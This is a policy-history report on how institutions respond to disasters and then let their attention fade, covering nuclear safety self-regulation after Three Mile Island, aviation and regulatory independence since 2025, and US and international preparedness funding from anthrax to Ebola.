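The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 melted part of a reactor's core but released very little radiation. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. The Option Space, a Substack on AI governance, compares the accident with other "warning shots" and describes its effects on the industry. A presidential commission called for changes at the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and utilities cancelled many planned reactors. In December 1979 the utilities created and funded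 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants.

According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, Three Mile Island convinced nuclear executives that a serious accident at the worst-run plant in the country could close all the others, because the public wouldn't care which company had caused it. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to want the others inspected. Few industries are in this position; an airline, for example, can sometimes gain passengers when a rival has a crash.

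INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, usually for a couple of weeks. The team includes engineers from other companies, who watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives of all the companies see how each plant did. According to Rees, executives dreaded a bad score in front of their peers, and INPO deliberately used that fear.

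INPO's ratings also affect reactor owners' insurance premiums. The NRC requires owners to carry property insurance, and one mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides nearly all of it, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. After large losses, it can charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. An accident at one company's plant would therefore cost the others money directly.

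The companies that INPO inspects also govern it. One description filed with the NRC lists a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member utilities. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that an advisory council of 9 to 15 outsiders exists partly to make up for this, but the council only gives advice.

INPO can't fine a company or shut a reactor, but it can appeal to a company's board, as Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO told the owner's board of directors that top management was to blame, and both the chief executive and the president soon left. Rees thought INPO worked partly because the NRC could step in, and companies put up with strict inspections by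 their peers because they expected the government to be worse.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. By INPO's count, the typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Frequent shutdowns suggest that a plant has faulty equipment or poorly trained operators, although a shutdown is a safety response and isn't dangerous in itself. Over the same period, reactors' electricity output rose from less than 60% of capacity to almost 90%.

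INPO's part in this is difficult to separate from other causes. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators were gaining experience, and INPO covered every plant from the start, so there are no uninspected American plants to compare. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit".

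The owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. After electricity deregulation, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose profits depended more directly on output. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared plants that changed owners with plants that didn't. She found that safety did not get worse at the sold plants and improved on some measures, though some people had worried that the buyers would cut corners.

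Profit and everyday safety therefore seem to go together at nuclear plants. This is less reassuring about rare accidents, because a company learns quickly that equipment failures cost money but can save money for years by taking a small risk of a meltdown.

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The previous autumn, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of December to check for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had heavily influenced that decision. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC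 and agreed to pay $28 million.

INPO missed the problem too. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, because INPO keeps its plant evaluations and scores secret, even from people who live near the reactors. It argues that workers and managers would be less honest if a report might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. NASA protects pilots who report to it for the same reason, but it publishes what it learns with the names removed. An advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential.

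### What Chernobyl added

Chernobyl, in April 1986, led to two international treaties within five months, whereas Three Mile Island had led to none. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The need for a duty to notify was obvious, because fallout had spread across Europe and the Soviet Union had kept quiet until Swedish workers detected it.

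The Option Space attributes the speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had experts, lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. Chatham House, a British think tank, gives the same explanation in its study of how crises change governance. This explanation seems right for these two treaties, but they required little of governments beyond communication, and rules about how to run a reactor took much longer.

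The operators then founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, copying INPO's peer inspections and exchange of data. By 2003 it had carried out 200 peer reviews, according to WANO (2003). It is weaker than INPO because its members answer to many different governments and most don't share an insurer. It also keeps its reviews confidential.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it came into force in 1996. It commits countries with nuclear power plants to general principles, such as keeping the regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Every three years, each country writes a report on its own plants, reads the others' reports, and answers questions at a meeting. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. The NRC and INPO jointly wrote the latest American report, *The United States of America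 Tenth National Report* (2026).

### Fukushima and the limits of the convention

Japan had joined the convention, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to WANO. But Japan's nuclear safety regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when a tsunami flooded the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. An inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the regulator, the government and the company.

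Japan then made the largest changes of any country. It replaced its regulator with a more independent one in 2012 and issued new standards in 2013. The standards applied to old reactors as well as new ones, so owners had to upgrade their plants before restarting them, and many reactors never restarted.

The international response to Fukushima was weaker than the response to Chernobyl. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on a non-binding action plan in 2011. Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have pushed countries to upgrade existing reactors. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the convention's members adopted a declaration instead.

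In the United States, the NRC ordered plants in 2012 to prepare for a long loss of power, for example by keeping portable pumps and generators on site. It also told owners to reassess the floods and earthquakes each plant might face. At some plants, the new estimates were worse than those used in the original design. NRC staff wanted a permanent rule requiring plants to protect the emergency equipment against the hazards in the new estimates. In January 2019, almost eight years after the Fukushima disaster, the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop that requirement. The rest of the rule went ahead, and the emergency equipment stayed in place.

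### Pressure on investigators and regulators since 2025

Even good data on near misses doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people in the deadliest US aviation disaster since 2001. The NTSB soon found that planes and helicopters near the airport had come dangerously close 85 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data on these near misses. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* that the board blamed the FAA in January 2026 for letting helicopters fly near the airport without safeguards, failing to review the data, and ignoring recommendations to move the helicopters.

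The board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and has called the agency's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. The main dispute is over equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the equipment would have warned the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The FAA's administrator said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it.

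The Senate passed a bill unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House passed its own bill in April 2026 by 396 to 10. Neither was law by mid-September. That isn't slow compared with the 1950s, when the Federal Aviation Act came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. In late November Homendy was pressing for safety fixes before the Army resumed practice flights near the airport (Carter, 2026, *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*).

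The NTSB has been losing members. President Trump fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, although the law allowed removal only for cause (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). In March 2026 the White House fired Todd Inman, who had led the board's team at the scene of the Washington collision. It accused him of drinking on the job and harassing staff, among other things. Inman denied this and called the firing "a political hit job" (Funk, 2026). In August the new vice chair announced his retirement, which would leave three members on the five-member board unless a replacement arrived by October 2 (Ryan, 2026).

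In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to overturn the precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from removal since 1935 (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The case involved the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces laws. A court could treat the NTSB differently because it only investigates and advises, but its members are clearly less secure than they were. The NTSB is still separate from the Department of Transportation, as Congress made it in 1974, but that separation doesn't protect its members from removal by the president.

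Trump has also fired a member of the NRC, and in May 2025 he ordered the agency to rewrite its rules and reduce "unnecessary burdens". In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes to reactor inspections. Together with other recent and proposed changes, these cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. In April they decided that by 2028 plant operators will lead the drills that test a plant's defences against armed attackers, and the NRC, which has led them until now, will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

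In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026) thinks it may be the agency's most important in a generation, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. By September the NRC had proposed nearly all of the rules that Trump's order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has argued that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for electricity is soaring, according to Acharya (2026) in *'Independence does not mean isolation'*.

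There is a real case for fewer inspections. Plants perform much better than they did in 2000, when the current inspection programme began, and 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the NRC also expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. If inspectors were repeating checks that rarely found problems, cutting their hours might do little harm to safety.

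But Reichman described the decline of tuberculosis control the same way, with success making the programme look less necessary. The NRC can restore inspections at a plant whose performance gets worse, as long as its indicators pick up the decline. The indicators missed it at Davis-Besse, which the NRC rated as a good performer until workers found the hole. And if Rees was right that companies accept INPO's inspections partly because they fear the NRC, a weaker NRC could make INPO weaker too.

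## Anthrax, SARS and influenza, 2001 to 2013

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. The first letters went out a week after the September 11 attacks, and within months Congress was spending billions of dollars on defences against biological weapons. Unlike the FAA, the new programmes had no dedicated tax. Hospitals, unlike nuclear operators, had no financial stake in each other's readiness. Most of the programmes needed Congress to approve their funding every year.

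### Grants for health departments and hospitals

The federal government had begun spending small sums on preparedness before the anthrax attacks. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* says that President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for better defences. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began giving states preparedness grants in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2001 these grants came to about $67 million a year.

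The first large sum came in January 2002, when President Bush signed a bill with $2.9 billion in emergency money for bioterrorism, including $1.1 billion for state, local and hospital preparedness, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. That money launched two grant programmes, now called Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP), which pays state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP). In June Congress authorised bioterrorism spending for five years, and from fiscal 2003 both programmes were in the regular budget, which seldom happens to programmes that begin with a supplemental appropriation.

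By September 2003, states had used only $563 million of the $1.1 billion in federal preparedness money for 2002, according to CIDRAP's *HHS releases $1.4 billion to states for public health preparedness*. Many were hiring, and salaries are paid over time, so they couldn't spend all the money at once.

The table shows the two programmes' awards in millions of dollars, and the last two columns adjust for consumer prices. PHEP's figures up to 2007 come from the CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. Its later figures, except for 2024, come from CDC (2010), *HHS funds strengthen national health security* and CIDRAP's *HHS readiness grants*. HPP's figures up to 2014 come from *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2019) by Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group that wants more money for both programmes. The 2024 figures for both come from GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026).

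| Fiscal year | PHEP, main awards | PHEP, one-off additions | HPP | PHEP main awards, 2024 prices | HPP, 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 918 | | 125 | 1,601 | 218 |
| 2003 | 870 | 100 (smallpox) | 498 | 1,483 | 849 |
| 2004 | 850 | | 498 | 1,411 | 827 |
| 2005 | 863 | 100 (influenza) | 471 | 1,386 | 757 |
| 2006 | 766 | 225 (influenza) | 460 | 1,193 | 716 |
| 2007 | 722 | 175 (influenza) | 415 | 1,092 | 628 |
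| 2010 | 698 | | 391 | 1,004 | 562 |
| 2013 | 584 | | 332 | 786 | 447 |
| 2014 | 612 | | 229 | 811 | 303 |
| 2024 | 654 | | 240 | 654 | 240 |

HPP then stayed between $229 million and $232 million a year until 2019. Congress appropriates more for PHEP than health departments receive. For 2024 it appropriated $735 million, of which the departments received $654 million in awards, and the CDC presumably spent most of the rest on support for the work. The PHEP appropriation was still $735 million in 2025 and 2026, and HPP's grants were still $240 million.

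The one-off additions hid the start of PHEP's decline. By 2006 the main awards were already 17% below their 2002 level, before adjusting for inflation. Health departments still received $991 million that year, more than in any earlier year, because the total included $225 million of temporary money for pandemic influenza.

For the retention ratio, PHEP's baseline is the $67 million of 2001, or $119 million in 2024 prices, and its peak is 2002. By 2024 it had kept

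(654 − 119) ÷ (1,601 − 119) = 0.36

HPP started from nothing and peaked in 2003.

| Programme | Ratio in 2013 | Ratio in 2024 | Ratio in 2024, ignoring inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEP | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| HPP | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

About half of PHEP's loss therefore came from rising prices. With flat funding and 3% inflation since 2024, the ratios for 2026 would be about 0.34 and 0.27.

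HPP did worse mainly because Congress cut it by about $100 million, nearly a third, for 2014, while health departments got slightly more than the year before. That autumn a nurse in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient. Yale New Haven Health System's *Impact of Federal Funding Reductions on Public Health and Hospital Emergency Preparedness* (2014) linked the infection to the shortage of training and protective equipment that such cuts cause. But the cut was only months old, and the hospital could have been unprepared for Ebola even without it.

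### Did the grants make the country better prepared?

Some of the effects are easy to count. Between 2003 and 2010, the number of states with a plan for pandemic influenza rose from 13 to 50, according to Yale New Haven Health System, and the number with a plan to receive and hand out drugs from the national stockpile rose from 2 to 50. PHEP also pays all or part of the salaries of nearly 6,000 people, according to Trust for America's Health (2024). But a plan may not work in an emergency, and the government has never had a good way to measure whether these plans would.

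In 2003 the White House budget office rated the CDC's grants "Results Not Demonstrated" and gave them 26% for results, according to its *Detailed Information on the CDC*. That may have been unfair, since the programme was barely a year old. But in February 2026 GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services still didn't collect or analyse information on whether states had the capabilities its own guidance lists, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen. The CDC and the agency that runs HPP had managed the two programmes jointly from 2012 to 2018, but by 2026 they had dropped their formal arrangements for working together.

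This makes it hard to judge the current dispute over the grants. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to end HPP, calling it "wasteful and unfocused", according to Scientific American's *Trump Aims to Cut Program Used to Help Hospitals Evacuate during Disasters*. It also proposed to cut PHEP by 52%, according to ASPPH's *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*. HPP's defenders can point to successes such as a bus fitted out as an ambulance, which helped move more than 100 nursing home patients after tornadoes in Arkansas, but neither side has figures showing what the programme as a whole achieves.

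Congress rejected both proposals. The law that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026 kept PHEP at $735 million, according to Trust for America's Health (2026). The group lists $307 million for HPP, but that figure covers a wider budget line, of which the grants are $240 million. The White House has again proposed ending the HPP grants, this time for 2027, according to the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the agency that runs them.

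The programmes have survived partly because every state gets some of the money. In 2025 HPP gave more than $20 million to Texas and nearly $29 million to California, and health officials in both states defended it in KFF Health News' *White House Calls This 9/11-Era Fund 'Wasteful.'* This kind of support seems much better at preventing abolition than slow decline. States will fight a proposal to end a programme, but inflation halves its value gradually, without a single cut for them to oppose.

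A retention ratio based on appropriations does not capture late payments or staff losses. In 2025, HPP's funds were due in July, but most reached the states in late September. The CDC lost about 28% of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026, although its funding was flat, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

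### Project BioShield and BARDA

A company has little reason to start developing a vaccine or drug against biological weapons if a future Congress might refuse to buy it. Hardly anyone except a government wants to buy an anthrax vaccine in bulk, for example, and developing one may take ten years.

Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, was an attempt to solve this. Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, an average of $559 million a year. The government could sign a contract for a product still years from approval and, in most cases, pay on delivery. Companies knew the money existed, and the government would lose little if a product failed.

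That left nearly all of the risk with the companies, and the large drug makers mostly stayed away. The first big contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, went to VaxGen, a small California company. The government cancelled it in December 2006, after VaxGen had problems with the vaccine's stability and missed a deadline to start a clinical trial.

The same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund the stage of development at which VaxGen had failed. BARDA pays companies in instalments through trials and manufacturing, and BioShield can then buy the product. Together they had added about a dozen products to the national stockpile by the end of BioShield's first decade.

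Although BioShield was funded in advance, later Congresses moved more than $2 billion out of the fund from 2009 onward. Most of it went to BARDA, and some went to research at the National Institutes of Health and to pandemic influenza. The transfers to BARDA were still close to the fund's original purpose, since BARDA was developing the products that BioShield was meant to buy. But they also left BARDA dependent on a fund that would run out in 2013.

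When the fund ran out, both programmes moved to yearly appropriations. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for BioShield over the next five years, or $560 million a year, but appropriated only about $254 million for 2014 and $255 million for 2015, according to the *FY15 PHSSEF Operating Plan*. BARDA received $413 million in 2014. Together they had $668 million that year, roughly the same as the old fund's yearly average after inflation, but companies lost the assurance that the government would still have money when they finished a product.

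Funding for BioShield and BARDA has since grown, helped by Ebola and COVID-19. For 2026 Congress gave BioShield $850 million and BARDA $1.05 billion. Grants to health departments and hospitals kept losing value despite the same shocks. One likely reason for the difference is that a handful of manufacturers depend on the government as their main customer and lobby for this funding. It may also be easier to ask for money for a vaccine than for a planner's salary.

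### Influenza money and the masks nobody replaced

In 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading across Asia. It had killed dozens of people, more than half of those known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from one person to another. Hurricane Katrina had just shown Americans that their government was unprepared for a disaster. In November President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress approved about $6.1 billion in two emergency bills over the next eight months.

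This surge was unusual because it came before the disaster. Much of the money went into things that would last, including vaccine factories and a stock of antiviral drugs. The additions to PHEP, which totaled $500 million between 2005 and 2007, paid for state planning and ended on schedule.

The pandemic came in 2009 from a different strain, H1N1, known as swine flu. In June Congress approved another $7.7 billion, most of it available only if the president asked for it. The CDC later estimated that the virus killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year, fewer than many people had feared. Most of the vaccine arrived after the worst of the autumn wave.

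The pandemic produced no lasting increase in the regular grants. Between 2010 and 2013, PHEP's awards fell 22% after inflation and HPP's fell 20%. Fading concern about disease wasn't the only cause. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, with spending caps in 2011 and automatic cuts in 2013, and federal programmes unrelated to disease lost money too. But two influenza scares in five years hadn't given PHEP and HPP any special protection from the cuts.

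The national stockpile's masks are a small example of the same problem. With the influenza money of 2006, the government bought about 104 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, and 52 million surgical masks. It sent out about 85 million N95s during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them, although a mask manufacturers' association and a federally backed task force urged it to. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile held about 13 million N95s, some of them expired.

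Replacing the stockpile's 85 million N95s would have cost well under $100 million, at less than a dollar each in normal times, and the stockpile's budget was around $500 million a year. But emergency money had paid for the first purchase, and the regular budget had no line for a second. The stockpile's managers also had to keep replacing expensive drugs as they expired. Chris Hamby and Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in The New York Times in 2021 that anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had taken nearly half of the budget for most of the previous decade.

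The managers had a reasonable argument for this choice. No one else would stock anthrax vaccine, whereas hospitals could buy masks from ordinary suppliers. The argument fails in a pandemic, when every hospital in the world wants masks at once and China, the main producer, needs them itself.

### SARS in Canada and Taiwan

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, spread from southern China in early 2003. It infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774 before health workers stopped it that July. Canada had 44 deaths, nearly all in the Toronto area, and Taiwan had 37 by the World Health Organization's count. In both places, most patients caught it in hospitals.

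Toronto went through a small cycle of panic and neglect within a single outbreak. In mid-May, Ontario ended its emergency and hospitals relaxed their precautions. Nurses at North York General Hospital warned that they were still seeing patients who seemed to have SARS, and a second wave was in fact already spreading through the hospital. Archie Campbell, the judge who led Ontario's inquiry, described these events in *Spring of Fear* (2006) and concluded that hospitals should protect their staff without waiting for scientific certainty about how a disease spreads.

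The federal review, *Learning from SARS* (2003), came out within months of the outbreak. The committee, led by the physician David Naylor, found that federal and provincial officials had shared data poorly and that nobody was clearly in charge. It called for a national agency with its own chief public health officer. The government set up the Public Health Agency of Canada in September 2004, quickly by the standards of this history, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in 2006.

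The agency survived, but it let some of its outbreak-warning work lapse. It ran the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, whose analysts use software to search news from around the world for signs of outbreaks. Canada had built the network in the late 1990s, and it had picked up early reports of the outbreak that became SARS. In the years before COVID-19, managers shifted some analysts to other work and began to require senior approval for the network's international alerts. After May 2019, the network sent no international alerts for over a year.

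Two official reviews in 2021 looked at how much this mattered. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, found that the network issued no alert about the new virus, and that the agency rated the risk to Canada as low until mid-March 2020. The agency's method for assessing risk didn't consider whether an outbreak might become a pandemic. An independent panel led by Margaret Bloodworth, a former national security adviser, found that the analysts had noticed the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 30, 2019, and included them in their report for Canadian officials the next day. So Canada probably lost little warning because of the weakened alerts. The larger failure was that officials didn't treat the warning they received as urgent.

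Canada's stockpile had the same problem as the American one. In 2019 the agency closed a warehouse in Regina and threw away about two million N95 masks, which had expired five years earlier.

Taiwan's worst moment came in April 2003, when the authorities sealed Heping Hospital in Taipei with about 1,000 staff, patients and visitors inside. The government then rewrote its infectious disease law and allowed a single command centre to direct all the ministries in an epidemic. It also designated a network of hospitals for infectious diseases, inspected hospitals' infection control, and required hospitals, local governments and the central government to keep protective equipment in stock.

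These arrangements were still working in 2020. On December 31, 2019, officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers, and they activated the command centre on January 20, before Taiwan had a confirmed case. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (2020), by Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook, counts at least 124 measures over the next five weeks and reports that the government had 44 million surgical masks, nearly two for each resident. The American stockpile had about one for every eleven residents. Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, while Canada recorded more than 15,000.

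Taiwan and Canada both had a frightening SARS outbreak with a similar number of deaths, and both made serious reforms soon afterwards. Canada's preparations weakened anyway, so a shock and a new agency aren't enough to keep a country prepared. The comparison is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that Taiwan learned from SARS and Canada forgot.

It is much harder to say why Taiwan's reforms lasted. Taiwan had several reasons to stay alert that Canada lacked. It is close to China and receives many travellers from there, and it isn't a member of the World Health Organization, so it can't count on others for warnings. It used its command centre for the 2009 pandemic and again for a new strain of bird flu in 2013, which kept people in practice. Canada's provinces run their own health systems, so a federal agency has less power to keep standards up. Any of these could explain the difference,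 and two cases aren't enough to tell which one does.

The death toll also doesn't show what the reforms achieved, because Taiwan is an island that closed its borders early. New Zealand used a similar strategy and kept its deaths to about 25 in 2020, although it had only one probable case of SARS in 2003. China, which had the most SARS cases of any country, responded by building an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were seeing patients with a pneumonia they couldn't identify, but local health officials kept the reports out of the system.

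## Ebola and the institutions it produced, 2014 to 2019

The West African Ebola epidemic infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September 2014 it reached Dallas, where two nurses later caught the virus from a patient. That December Congress voted $5.4 billion in emergency money. By the end of 2018, governments and donors had also set up a vaccine fund, an insurance scheme, a White House office and an international watchdog. These all came out of the same epidemic, so it is easier to compare how well each design lasted.

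### Where the $5.4 billion went

President Obama asked for $6.2 billion in early November 2014, and Congress approved most of it about six weeks later. According to *The U.S. Response to Ebola*, a brief from the health policy research group KFF, 69% of the approved money was for work abroad, 21% for work at home and 10% for research. Congress exempted all of it from the budget caps.

Most of the foreign money was for ending the epidemic and repairing the damage. Only $909 million, about 17% of the package, was specifically for helping other countries prevent and detect future outbreaks, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*. The CDC received $597 million of this and had until September 2019 to spend it. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) received the other $312 million, with no deadline. Some of the domestic money also paid for preparedness,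 such as refitting hospitals.

Much of the response money came after the worst of the epidemic was over. New Ebola cases fell from about 950 a week in September 2014 to five a week by July 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of the Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*. In March 2016 the State Department and USAID still hadn't committed about half of their $2.5 billion. By then Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that causes birth defects, was spreading through the Americas.

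In February, Obama had asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika. Some members of the House Appropriations Committee wanted the administration to use up the Ebola money first. USAID's head, Gayle Smith, argued that West Africa still needed that money for laboratories, disease surveillance and training. In April, the administration redirected $589 million to Zika, including $510 million of Ebola money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*.

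The transfer took less from preparedness than its size suggests. Of the $510 million, $80 million went to the CDC for more work on Ebola. At least $295 million came from an account for economic support, and any money left unspent in that account would have expired in September. Congress voted $1.1 billion for Zika at the end of that month, seven months after the request, so for most of 2016 the government funded its Zika response largely with money left over from Ebola. Congress later put $138 million of unspent Ebola money into preparedness abroad.

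### The CDC withdrawal that didn't happen

The CDC used its $597 million to help other countries train epidemiologists, run laboratories and set up emergency operations centres. This work needs permanent staff, but the funding was temporary. In January 2018 the head of the CDC's global health centre told staff that without new funding the agency would concentrate on 10 countries and wind down its work in 39 others. The White House had proposed cutting the programme from about $180 million a year to about $60 million, according to WGBH's *Trump Proposes Deep Cuts In Detecting Disease Outbreaks Worldwide* (2018).

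Congress raised the CDC's regular budget instead, and the withdrawal never took place. Two years later several politicians, including Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, said it had. The CDC told FactCheck.org that this was untrue and that it was working in more than 60 countries (*False Claim About CDC’s Global Anti-Pandemic Work*, 2020).

The table uses KFF's figures for global health security, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. USAID's emergency money includes $146 million from the Zika law in 2016 and the unspent Ebola money in 2018 and 2019.

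| Fiscal year | USAID, regular | USAID, emergency | CDC, regular | CDC, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 73 | | 63 | |
| 2015 | 73 | 312 | 55 | 597 |
| 2016 | 73 | 146 | 55 | |
| 2017 | 73 | | 58 | |
| 2018 | 73 | 100 | 108 | |
| 2019 | 100 | 38 | 108 | |
| 2020 | 100 | | 183 | |

The two agencies' regular funding nearly doubled between 2014 and 2020, even after adjusting for inflation. COVID-19 can't explain this, because Congress passed the 2020 budget in December 2019. KFF thinks the CDC's increase was partly a response to the approaching end of the Ebola money. The five-year deadline probably helped, since it gave the CDC time to show Congress how it was using the money and to warn what would happen when it ran out.

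The retention ratio looks much worse because Congress appropriated five years of the CDC's money in a single year. Counting the money in the year it was appropriated, and adjusting for inflation, the CDC had kept 0.18 of its surge by 2020. If it spent the $597 million evenly over five years, the ratio is between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on which year is used as the peak. That range is closer to what the CDC's partner countries would have noticed.

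The gains at these two agencies didn't raise total American spending on global health security, at least at first, because funding for the Defense Department's programme against biological threats fell from $320 million in 2014 to $198 million in 2019. The total was about $500 million in both years, which is a decline after inflation.

### CEPI and the vaccines nobody would buy

An experimental Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys by 2005, but it sat unused for years because Ebola outbreaks were rare and struck people who couldn't pay. A trial in Guinea found it highly effective in 2015, when the epidemic was nearly over. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in January 2017 to try to get other vaccines ready for such a trial before an outbreak started.

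Norway, Germany, Japan, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust launched CEPI with $460 million. It chose a few dangerous diseases whose vaccines had little commercial market, starting with Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, a relative of SARS. It pays universities and companies to take vaccines for these diseases through early human trials, and funds methods for quickly making vaccines against new viruses. Donors pledge money for several years at a time, so the work doesn't depend on a yearly vote in any one country.

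By the end of 2019, CEPI had raised about $750 million, short of its five-year target of $1 billion. Its funding still grew during years when interest in epidemics would usually be expected to fade.

CEPI was also ready when COVID-19 arrived. On January 23, 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including Moderna's. It had already been paying Oxford University to develop a MERS vaccine, and Oxford's researchers used the same design for the COVID-19 vaccine they made with AstraZeneca. But Oxford's work on MERS had begun with British government money, and Moderna got most of its support from the US government. Both vaccines would probably have been developed without CEPI, though perhaps a little later.

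After that success, CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026. Donors pledged about $1.5 billion at a conference in London in March 2022, less than half the request but more than CEPI's original target.

### Pandemic bonds

The World Bank responded to Ebola by creating the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, the insurance-backed fund whose donors were losing interest when Kim complained about panic and neglect. The Bank argued that such a fund could have released $100 million in July 2014. Money on that scale took another three months to arrive, and the number of cases grew tenfold in that time.

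In June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds that would run for three years. It also arranged $105 million of similar cover through contracts called swaps. The bonds worked like this:

1. Investors paid for the bonds, and the Bank held their money.
2. Investors received a market interest rate plus a premium, which donors and the Bank's fund for poor countries paid for. The premium was 6.5% a year on the safer bonds ($225 million) and 11.1% on the riskier ones ($95 million).
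3. If an outbreak met a set of conditions written into the bonds, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries.
4. Otherwise investors would get their money back in July 2020.

To qualify for a payout, a coronavirus outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old, still be growing, and have killed at least 250 people in developing countries, including at least 20 in a second country. The payout rose with the number of deaths and affected countries. The rules for Ebola were similar, with $45 million available at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500.

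Strict conditions made the insurance cheaper and let investors price the risk, but they also kept the bonds from paying out for the next big Ebola outbreak, which began in eastern Congo in August 2018 and killed nearly 2,300 people. That death toll was high enough for a $90 million payout, but the bonds also required more deaths in a second country than the handful in Uganda. A separate pool of donors' cash provided about $60 million. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in Nature in 2019 that the bonds were badly designed because they paid only after an outbreak had grown large, when stopping it early is far cheaper.

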